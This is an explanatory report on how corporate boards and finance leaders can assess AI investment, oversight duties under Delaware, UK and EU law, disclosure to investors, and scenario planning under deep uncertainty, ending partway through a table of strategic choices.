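# How boards and finance leaders can assess the long-term risks and opportunities of AI

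## What boards and finance leaders are asked to decide about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming, reading contracts or answering customers. Most AI that companies buy now runs on general-purpose models, which are very large programs that a few firms train on text, code and images and then rent out. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many listed companies have gone from testing AI to relying on it in their core operations. According to *How Do Public Companies Manage and Disclose AI Risk?* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, adoption at some of these companies may have moved faster than governance, the arrangements by which leaders direct and check what a company does.

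Boards and finance leaders have to commit money and reputation to AI for years ahead, while well-informed people disagree about what it will be able to do by then. Waiting is also a choice, since competitors and suppliers will keep adopting AI.

### Who decides what

Shareholders elect a board of directors to govern a company for them (trustees have much the same role in a charity or university). The board approves the strategy and the largest spending, appoints the chief executive who runs the business, and oversees risk under legal duties. Its committees examine parts of this work more closely. Many boards leave enterprise risk management, the company-wide process of listing and ranking what could go wrong, to an audit or risk committee. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), recommends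 that management add AI to that process and that the full board still see the overall picture, for example in a yearly report.

Within the limits the board sets, the chief financial officer (CFO) decides which proposals get money and tests the forecasts behind them. A strategy team prepares the options by working out what competitors are doing, what each option costs and which assumptions it depends on.

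In practice these responsibilities overlap, and more of them tend to fall to the chief executive. *Split Decisions*, a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members by the consultancy BCG, found that most people in both groups want the executive team as a whole to own AI strategy, yet 47% of the chief executives said they lead the implementation themselves. This matters because directors work part-time and rely heavily on information from management, as Jørgensen and Heide (2026) point out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. A chief executive who runs the AI programme, chooses its measures of success and then reports on it to the board is close to what Sandlin and colleagues call "circular governance", where managers set the terms on which the board checks them. Having the CFO test the numbers separately is a partial remedy, though the CFO usually reports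 to the same chief executive.

### The three decisions

The board and the CFO have to decide how much to invest in AI, including software licences, data systems, specialist staff and retraining. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* advises boards to agree on where the company should lead, lag or exit. Much of the spending never comes before the board because individual pilots are often too small, so a company can spend a large amount in total without any director having approved it.

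They also have to choose knowingly which mix of risks to accept, because no option is free of risk. Using AI brings some errors, some dependence on outside suppliers and some legal exposure, while refusing to use it creates the risk of losing customers to a cheaper competitor.

The remaining decision is what the company tells investors about its use of AI, which laws and standards it publicly supports, and which campaigns it funds. Boards and finance leaders have reason not to leave this to the communications department, because public statements can constrain investment decisions. A company that has promised investors large savings from AI, for example, will find it harder to stop a failing project.

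### Developers, deployers, suppliers and investors

What a board should worry about depends on where its organisation stands in relation to the technology.

AI developers such as Anthropic train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, then on 9 June 2026 made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue, and one that releases a model takes on responsibility for what people do with it.

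Most organisations are AI deployers, which means they use or build on models made by others. After the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, apologised to customers for the disruption, and later restored the service. A deployer that had built its claims desk on Fable 5 would have faced an outage that its own engineers could not repair. Deployers also face faults that they cannot easily inspect. Sandlin and colleagues note that a model can give different answers to identical inputs, and that some problems appear only once a tool is in use at scale. A professional adviser's use of AI can also expose an organisation to risk. Sandlin and colleagues describe a technology company whose board asked its audit firm how it used AI and whether client data could leak from one audit to another.

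A supplier to the AI industry sells it chips, buildings, power equipment or services. A hypothetical manufacturer of electrical transformers might get half its orders from builders of data centres and use no AI itself. It depends on the industry's capital spending, so it can lose business even when the technology does well. If developers find a way to train good models with half the electricity, deployers gain but the transformer maker loses orders.

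A pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies without controlling any of them, so it depends on their boards, most of which it will never meet, to oversee AI. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, which draws on data about almost 3,000 companies, describes weak board oversight of AI as a potentially "unpriced risk" in portfolios, meaning that share prices may not yet reflect it.

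Many organisations are exposed to AI in more than one role. A bank that automates its call centre and also lends to data-centre builders is both a deployer and, in effect, an investor. These two exposures may go wrong at the same time or may offset each other. Boards that look only at the AI tools used in their own offices will miss the exposure from lending or investment.

### Advanced AI, transformative AI and the five-year plan

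Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as the strongest models of 2026, able to do long professional tasks with little supervision. Transformative AI means AI that changes economic growth or the prospects of human survival on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Companies can already buy advanced AI. Whether and when it will become transformative is an open question, so transformative AI belongs in a plan as a scenario.

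As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents. A user gives them a goal, and they plan the steps, operate other software and check the results. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the model led on nearly all the benchmarks the company tested, with exceptional results in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research. By December, newer models had overtaken it. A five-year plan that a board approved at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would be expiring now. A plan for 2027 to 2031 could easily become as outdated. Quarterly board meetings look slow compared with this pace of change, and Sandlin and colleagues suggest that some boards ask management for monthly or fortnightly reports on AI.

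### Four ideas from finance

A few standard concepts recur whenever people argue about AI spending. The numbers below are invented.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an insurer thinks that an AI tool for handling claims has a 60% chance of saving $5 million, a 30% chance of saving $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $8 million in compensation to wrongly refused customers. The expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 8, or $2.5 million. If an $8 million loss would bankrupt the insurer, that positive average is a weak reason to use the tool.

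The discount rate is the annual rate at which a company marks down future money to compare it with money today. It reflects what the company could earn by investing elsewhere and, usually, an allowance for risk. At 5%, $1 million due in ten years is worth about $614,000 now, and at 10% about $386,000. A high discount rate therefore gives distant benefits and harms little weight.

Net present value (NPV) is the sum of a project's expected future cash flows, after discounting, minus its cost:

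$$\text{NPV} = -C + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{F_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C$ is the cost today, $F_t$ the expected cash flow in year $t$, $r$ the discount rate and $T$ the number of years the project lasts. The usual rule is to accept projects with a positive NPV. Consider an AI system that costs $10 million and saves $3 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 8%, the savings are worth $11.98 million today, so the NPV is about $2.0 million and the CFO should approve the system.

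Now suppose that a much better model appears in year three, every competitor adopts it, and price competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers. With only three years of savings, the NPV is about −$2.3 million, and with four it is still slightly negative. The project is worthwhile only if the savings last through the fifth year, which is the hardest to predict. If the only two possibilities are three years and five, the company needs to put the chance of five at more than about 53% to justify the purchase. The NPV formula is still valid, but whether to buy the software now depends on how AI will develop, and the finance department has no special knowledge of that.

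An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on people outside the company. Say a bank spends $1 million on a method for detecting AI-generated fraud and publishes it. The bank saves $600,000, and other banks and their customers save $3 million. Leaving discounting aside, the project loses the bank $400,000, so a CFO who follows the NPV rule will turn it down, even though it would leave society as a whole $2.6 million better off.

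### How prepared boards are

In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (September 2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needs stronger AI skills to provide more effective oversight. Asked which AI risks concern them most, 44% chose significant investment without clear returns, compared with 69% who chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property and 35% who chose overreliance on AI outputs. Both questions allowed up to three answers, so directors who did not choose poor returns may still worry about them, but less than about the risks they chose.

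Asking boards what they have done is probably more informative than asking what they feel they lack. In the 2025 NACD survey that Sandlin and colleagues use, more than 62% of respondents said their boards set aside agenda time for AI. Only 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt the company, 21% had audited where the company was using it, and just over 11% had approved an annual AI budget. Those figures are over a year old and have likely risen. Still, far more boards had set aside time for AI than had approved a budget for it, and regular discussion remains far from universal, as Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports.

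*Corporate AI Governance* (2026), published on 3 December by IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research and training consortium, covers the TSX 60, an index of large companies on the Toronto exchange. In 2026, 93% of these companies identified AI as a significant risk, up from 75% a year earlier, and 87% reported direct board oversight of AI, up from 58%. But few gave details of what they do about the risks. IVADO recommends that boards define and strengthen their AI literacy and modernise their risk frameworks, and that governments give clearer guidance.

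These numbers are compatible with PwC's because PwC surveyed individuals about what their boards lack, while the Canadian figures count what companies report about themselves. A board can truthfully report that it oversees AI even if most of its members would say they understand it poorly. Such reports are also weak evidence of what companies do. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in annual reports, warns that "disclosure is not exposure". A company that writes at length about AI risk may have more demanding investors, and one that writes little may have failed to notice the risk, chosen to keep quiet or have nothing material to report. Among large US companies, the share disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Their exposure is unlikely to have grown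 sevenfold in two years. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that passages about AI in securities filings became 6.3 times as frequent between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, but those describing AI in operation became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from about 26% to 13%.

Most boards will have to train their existing directors in AI, because they cannot close the skills gap quickly by recruiting. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) counted 364 new independent directors out of 5,204, the fewest new directors since 2016. Even if all of them had been AI specialists, boards would have gained an average of only 0.7 each. Most were unlikely to be specialists, given what directors look for. In PwC's survey, 81% called fit with the board's culture very important in a new candidate, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity.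 The Conference Board found that companies disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021.

How much do those directors know now? The answer depends heavily on who gives it. In BCG's survey 75% of board members rated their own AI knowledge as level with or ahead of their peers', while nearly 40% of chief executives said that boards lack an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. When The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI. Governance professionals, the people who support boards in their work, are harsher: only 6.5% of the more than 300 who answered CGI's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026) rated their board's AI capability as strong. The samples and questions differ, so nobody should read these as four measurements of one quantity. But position clearly colours judgement. PwC's *Board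 effectiveness* (2026) asked executives to rate their boards overall, and 95% of those who sit on the board chose good or excellent, against 17% of those who rarely deal with it. Perhaps insiders see good work that others miss, or perhaps they are marking their own homework. The survey cannot separate the two. (PwC and BCG also sell advice to companies on these problems, which may influence what they ask.)

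None of these surveys tested what directors know, and self-ratings were a poor guide to test scores when researchers studied teachers. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese schoolteachers and trainee teachers both a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test built around classroom situations. The correlations between the two ran from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for less than 6% of the variation in test scores. The mismatch between self-ratings and knowledge could be smaller or larger among directors. A board would learn more about how prepared it is from an exercise than from a questionnaire. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company that found gaps in its procedures by putting its directors through a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination, in which they had to work out the risks and decide how to respond.

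## What the law and investors require of directors

Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, which has a specialist business court, so Delaware's judges decide what most large American boards owe their shareholders. Under the case law, directors are free to be wrong about AI, even expensively wrong, but they have much less freedom to avoid finding out what it is doing in their company. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, makes a stronger claim than the cases support, that deciding to deploy AI can expose directors to personal liability before the tool is in use.

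### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule is a presumption that directors made an informed decision in good faith and honestly believed it was good for the company. Shareholders who challenge the decision must first rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that directors stood to gain personally or barely looked at the facts. If they can't, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise.

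If a board spends $200 million on AI customer service after questioning the CFO and reading two outside reviews, and customers then leave in large numbers, the shareholders lose money but have no claim against the directors. The same is true if the board turns the project down and loses those customers to a competitor. Judges give directors this much latitude partly because judges see every decision in hindsight. Directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would also avoid risks that shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies, want them to take.

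Directors breach their duty of care if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. But companies routinely adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for such a breach. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who seek damages from directors after a disaster usually have to show one of these.

### How the duty of oversight developed

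Many corporate disasters involve no board decision, because the directors did not know what was happening. The duty of oversight covers these cases. It goes back to a 1996 ruling on Caremark International, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen, who approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also wrote that failed oversight, the basis of what lawyers still call Caremark claims, is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

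Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit over a bank that had paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost because the board had set up a compliance programme and received reports from it. The court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they fail altogether to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to watch it, which includes ignoring its warnings ("red flags"). In both cases the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. That makes the breach a matter of loyalty, so the charter clause does not protect them. If poor judgment were enough, judges would have to decide after every accident how closely the directors should have been watching, which would largely undo the business judgment rule.

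*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could meet this test. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that government inspectors visited the factories and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream and that the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

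Two years later, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its first call after the first crash was optional for directors, and the audit committee discussed the crash in parts of five-minute slots, mainly in terms of supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. In February 2019 the board decided to delay its own investigation. Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that named safety as an "enduring value" and to the board's close interest in government certification, but Zurn inferred that the directors had followed certification because it affected schedules and revenue. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021)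 reported, the claim survived the motion to dismiss on both grounds, that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes.

Under the settlement that followed, Boeing received $237.5 million and had to reform its board. The money went to the company because these are derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders who want to bypass it must set out detailed facts suggesting that too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability for the board to judge the matter impartially. Most suits fail at this point, and those that survive tend to settle, as Boeing's did without any court finding its directors liable. Trials are rare. One began in July 2025 over an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, and settled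 on its second day. Yehonatan Shiman described it on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as perhaps the first Caremark trial involving a public company director.

### Is it a breach to wait and see?

These cases suggest an argument against boards that put off dealing with AI. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and watch a system that reports the company's central risks.
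2. AI is now a central risk for the company.
3. A board that waits to see how AI develops has no system for reporting on it.
4. The directors know that they have no such system.
5. Therefore the directors are knowingly neglecting their duty, which is bad faith.

Premise 1 is too broad. Shareholders have won rulings mainly when directors neglected risks involving legal compliance or the safety of a regulated product. Losing business to a faster competitor may be the largest risk that AI poses to a company, but Delaware judges leave business risks like this to directors.

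Premise 2 is true of only some companies. Premise 3 is the weakest because "wait and see" can mean two different things. One board might postpone spending but have management report every quarter on which AI tools employees use, which laws apply to those tools and what competitors are doing. That board has made a business judgment. Another might keep AI off its agenda, and only that board fits the premise. Many boards may be doing the same, since few in the 2025 NACD survey had audited where AI was in use.

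The remaining question is whether the directors knew they were neglecting a duty. Having read that AI is important does not show that they did. But a director who received a legal memo on the company's AI tools and still never asked for a report will find it harder to plead ignorance.

So the argument doesn't hold for cautious boards in general. It could succeed against a board whose company already uses AI for something the law regulates closely, if no one reports to the directors on whether the AI works.

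### The second Boeing suit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and not put them back. Federal inspectors later listed 97 alleged breaches of the rules at Boeing and its supplier. Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers, claiming that the board had ignored dozens of red flags.

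Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. The judge had allowed the earlier claims against Boeing but ruled differently this time because of what the board had done since. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and a new committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The pension funds had filled 95 pages with warnings from the reports these directors received. Zurn replied that their theory would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

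In Zurn's account, a warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, signals a breach of the law or an approaching disaster so clearly that ignoring it implies conscious neglect, and resembles what later went wrong. This is a demanding test. Boeing's directors had learned that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and they learned from a 2023 report that management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still treated this as a continuing problem that managers were working on. She also cited a 2022 ruling in which the court said that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

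That last point hurts the case against cautious boards the most, because slow adoption is a business risk. The ruling also weakens a common excuse for not asking about AI, that a written record of problems will help plaintiffs, since Boeing's records helped its directors. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), a note by a law firm that advises many boards, calls a documented good-faith effort a "bulwark" against liability.

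It is unclear how far other judges will follow Zurn. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast her ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. There Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag and that several weak warnings could add up to one. The bank's directors had not ignored the illegal practice, but they had taken a year and a half to end it while they planned how to replace the revenue. McCormick thought this delay could show bad faith. The two rulings are compatible, since Boeing's board had not deliberately put profit before compliance. But a board whose company makes money from an unlawful AI tool should pay more attention to the Regions ruling.

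### Three boards

A bank might use AI agents to screen payments for money laundering and decide on loans. Both activities are heavily regulated, and Meson says a duty of board-level oversight "almost certainly applies" to them. The bank cannot pass this responsibility to its AI supplier. US regulators hold lenders to the same consumer protection rules whether a person or a model turns an applicant down. Meson also cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee.

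Suppose the number of suspicious payments the agents report falls from 1,000 a month to 400, while customers make as many payments as before. The directors may see this as good news, or may never hear of it. The law professor Pierluigi Matera points out in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that when AI does the monitoring, it also determines which warnings the board receives. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, but they can ignore signs that the monitoring has stopped working, such as an unexplained drop in alerts or a growing gap between the model's results and what regulators and whistleblowers report. If the bank's directors learned of the drop in March, received two letters from the regulator by June and asked no questions, they would face a serious risk of liability. If they had ordered human analysts to check the agents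 and the analysts had missed the fault, the directors would probably not be liable.

The bank's executives also have a duty of oversight. A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended that duty to officers, each within their own area. A CFO who relies on AI agents to close the accounts would therefore have to supervise them and report credible signs of failure. Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that officers often work much closer to such systems than the board does.

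A retailer might have only a few pilots, such as one that drafts product descriptions and another that forecasts demand. A bad forecast would leave it with too much stock, so its board could reasonably settle for a yearly list of AI tools, provided that the list is complete. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used a supplier's facial recognition system in its shops, and the Federal Trade Commission took action against the company for failing to test and monitor it properly. A tool like that may look like any other pilot in the budget. The retailer's directors therefore need someone to sort the pilots by the legal requirements that apply to them, because a pilot's cost is a poor guide to its legal risk.

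The third board runs a furniture company and has never discussed whether advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe, but it has almost certainly breached no duty. No law requires a furniture maker to guard against such an event, and nothing in its reports suggests one that the company could cause or prevent. Directors also owe the duty of oversight to the company, so the duty covers harm to others only if that harm also hurts the company or involves breaking the law. The answer is different for an AI developer, because the safety of its models is roughly as central to its business as aircraft safety is to Boeing's, and legislators have begun to regulate catastrophic risk directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks and to report critical safety incidents. Once a statute covers a speculative risk, a company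 that ignores the risk fails to comply with the law, however unlikely the event.

### Oversight suits about AI

All of this applies old rulings to new facts. No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reviewed the subject in May 2026 (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). They expect that when no one can explain why a model behaved as it did, a company will struggle to diagnose the failure and to convince a court that it has dealt with it.

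Shareholders have started to sue directors and executives over how their companies train AI models. In November 2026, shareholders sued Alphabet's board in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, they allege that the directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations against Apple's directors and officers, including that the company used hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that Illinois requires. A pension plan had sued Adobe's executives over training data in April, and AI Law Wiki's *SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust v Narayen* describes the theory behind that suit as novel.

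These are allegations, and if the Alphabet case takes 18 months, as the second Boeing suit did from complaint to dismissal, a ruling would not come until the spring of 2028. The suit could be expensive even without a ruling. Alphabet's previous derivative suit, over competition law, ended in a $500 million settlement in 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. All three AI suits accuse companies of breaking the law in their haste to build AI, and none accuses a board of moving too slowly.

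In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) read the duty more broadly. They argue that Nvidia's directors should have questioned sales to a Singapore firm suspected of passing restricted chips to China (Nvidia says its review found no evidence of this). Export controls are law, so the example fits the doctrine well enough. But they also write that boards must watch for dangers that were "unforeseeable or unanticipated", and the 2026 Boeing ruling does not support that, since directors cannot knowingly disregard a risk that no one could foresee.

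### Britain and the European Union

In the UK, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also have regard to, among other things, the likely long-term consequences of their decisions, employees' interests and the effect on the community. A board that wants to replace half its staff with AI agents must therefore consider those employees' interests, but it may still go ahead.

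The test is what the director honestly believed, so courts rarely interfere. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity that held Shell shares, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy, partly because directors have to weigh many considerations that a court is badly placed to rank. A court would probably also refuse to allow a suit over a company's AI strategy. Directors also owe a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. British law is stricter than Delaware's here, because a company cannot excuse directors from this duty in advance in its constitution.

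The EU's AI Act places duties on companies, separate from directors' duty of loyalty. It applies to developers and deployers, including foreign ones whose systems produce results used in the EU. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit scoring. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

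Fines under the Act reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches. The Act also affects directors indirectly, because each duty it creates turns a business question about AI into a matter of legal compliance, which Delaware judges expect boards to monitor. An American bank that scores European borrowers would have to consider both the fines and its board's duty to monitor compliance.

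### What companies must tell investors

US securities law requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports the material factors that make their shares risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court has told judges to weigh both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

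Suppose a retailer worth $10 billion sees a 50% chance of wasting $10 million on an AI pilot, and a 2% chance that a faulty hiring tool will cost it $1.5 billion in claims and lost business. The expected losses are $5 million and $30 million. The hiring tool has the larger expected loss, and its failure would destroy 15% of the company's value, so the retailer has more reason to include that risk in its report. An unlikely risk can therefore be material, although courts apply no numerical threshold.

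Companies mention AI risk far more often than they did in 2023, but investors learn little from the increase if the passages are interchangeable. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* found few specifics about the AI systems companies have in operation, and IVADO found few about what companies do to address the risks they name. A bank or a brewery could equally write that "our use of AI may expose us to legal and reputational harm". Investors would learn more if a lender disclosed that AI makes 40% of its credit decisions, that one supplier provides the model and that an audit found errors in 3% of refusals.

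Vague risk disclosures can lead to lawsuits, although lawyers have reason to prefer them because a plaintiff might prove any specific statement false. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet over filings that presented security failures as a possibility when, according to the shareholders, the company had already discovered one. A company risks a similar suit if it warns that its AI "could" produce discriminatory results after its own tests have shown that it does.

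Boeing's experience suggests that directors may face more legal risk from what they say about oversight than from how they carry it out. Disclosure claims arising from the door plug survived a motion to dismiss in federal court. That did not sway Zurn, because those claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about safety, while the Delaware claims before her concerned how the board had supervised it. A board could likewise oversee AI well enough to satisfy Delaware law and still face a suit because the annual report called its controls "rigorous".

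### What investors ask for

Investors can vote against a director without proving the bad faith that Delaware law requires for liability. Few have the staff to study thousands of companies, so many rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added AI oversight to its US guidelines for 2025. It expects companies that develop or use AI to disclose how their boards oversee it. Normally it will not recommend voting against directors over AI oversight, but it may if poor oversight, even through carelessness alone, has materially harmed shareholders.

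A single policy of this kind is likely to become less influential. Glass Lewis says that from 2027 it will stop issuing one standard set of recommendations and will tailor its advice to each client's views. A board will then need to know what its largest shareholders think about AI, and it can ask them.

Shareholders can also put their own proposals to a vote. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a proposal from the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37% of the votes. A similar one at Netflix that June won about 43%. Both failed, and such votes are usually only advisory. But support on that scale has to include large institutions, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General were among those that backed the Apple proposal. Both proposals were only requests for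 information. That probably helps to explain the support, because a fund can want to know more about a company's AI without having a view on how much of it the company should use.

Shareholders now have less room to get proposals on the ballot. For the 2026 season, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals, which left companies freer to decide which to exclude. By November 2026, a headline in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's news digest described the end of Rule 14a-8, the federal rule behind these proposals, as looming. Without the rule, investors who want to know how a company oversees AI would have to rely more on private meetings and votes against directors. The absence of shareholder proposals at an annual meeting would then be weaker evidence that shareholders are content.

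## Planning when the course of AI is unknown

The law allows directors to make informed bets on AI that fail, but it offers little guidance on which bets to make. Finance departments usually weight each outcome by its probability, as with the insurer whose claims tool had a 60% chance of saving $5 million. That works if someone can defend the 60%. But informed people disagree so widely about how AI will develop over five or ten years that the result depends largely on who chooses the probabilities.

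### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a company knows the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from long records, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unlike earlier ones for any record to help. An insurer that sells ten thousand fire policies can predict its total payments quite closely, but there is no comparable record of economies adopting advanced AI. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes.

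In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. *Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) divides uncertainty into four levels. At level 1, a single forecast is accurate enough to act on. At level 2, the future will be one of a few distinct outcomes. At level 3, it could fall anywhere within a range. At level 4, managers cannot say where the range ends.

One company can face all four levels at once. For a hypothetical firm that processes claims for insurers, next quarter's software bill is at level 1. Whether a regulator will let AI refuse a claim without human approval is at level 2, since the answer is yes or no. The price of processing a claim in 2030 is at level 3, and what insurers would still buy from the firm if AI became transformative is probably at level 4.

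Courtney's *Decision-driven scenarios for assessing four levels of uncertainty* (2003) argues that the level of uncertainty should determine the method. An ordinary NPV is enough at level 1, and a decision tree with probabilities suits level 2. Scenarios are most useful at level 3. At level 4, planners have little beyond analogies with earlier technologies. Courtney and colleagues worried that managers either trust a precise forecast or give up on analysis altogether. They thought level 4 was rare, but after the 2008 financial crisis Courtney told McKinsey Quarterly that most important decisions sit at levels 3 and 4. AI has probably moved more decisions to those levels, though much of a company's AI spending still faces only level 1 or 2 uncertainty and needs no scenarios.

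### How to build scenarios

A scenario is a consistent description of one way the future could go. Planners use it to find out which decisions would fail in that future, and they don't have to believe it will happen.

They start by choosing drivers, the forces that would greatly change the company's results and nobody can predict well. An ageing population matters to insurers but is predictable, so it belongs in every scenario. The claims firm might choose how fast AI improves, whether regulators let it decide claims alone, and whether insurers can rent models cheaply enough to do the work themselves.

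If the first driver can take three values and the others two each, there are 12 combinations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five futures from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, used morphological analysis, in which planners lay out all the values in a grid and discard combinations whose values contradict each other. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is simpler, with four futures based on AI progress and trends in workers' skills. A board can probably keep three or four scenarios in mind. If two would lead the company to the same decision, the board can drop one.

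Each scenario then has to reach the accounts. The claims firm now handles 10 million claims a year at $40 each, which cost it $36 each, so it makes $40 million. Suppose it does nothing about AI, and that its costs and staff rise and fall with the number of claims. By 2030 the three scenarios might look like this:

| If the firm holds back | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
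| Price per claim | $38 | $34 | $16 |
| Claims a year | 10 million | 10 million | 6 million |
| Revenue | $380 million | $340 million | $96 million |
| Cost | $360 million | $360 million | $216 million |
| Operating profit | $20 million | −$20 million | −$120 million |
| Staff | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Strongest competitors | Similar firms | Similar firms using AI | Insurers doing the work themselves |

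Filling in the table is often more useful than the figures themselves, because someone has to explain why the price falls to $16. It falls because insurers can rent the same models, which is the firm's weak point.

The last step is to name the signs that would show which scenario is arriving. A good sign comes early and is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. A rival's bid to process claims for less than $30 would be informative, as would a large insurer's decision not to renew. A new record on an AI test would be less informative, because it would occur under both steady and fast progress. Each sign needs a threshold, a date and a person to watch for it, or the scenarios will go unused.

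### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Suppose that instead of holding back, the firm could invest in stages or go all-in and rebuild the business around AI agents at once. The table shows its operating profit in 2030, in $ millions, after the cost of the AI.

| Choice | Slow | Steady | Fast | Average with equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20 | −20 | −120 | −40 | 270 |
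| Staged | 5 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 90 |
| All-in | −80 | 50 | 150 | 40 | 100 |

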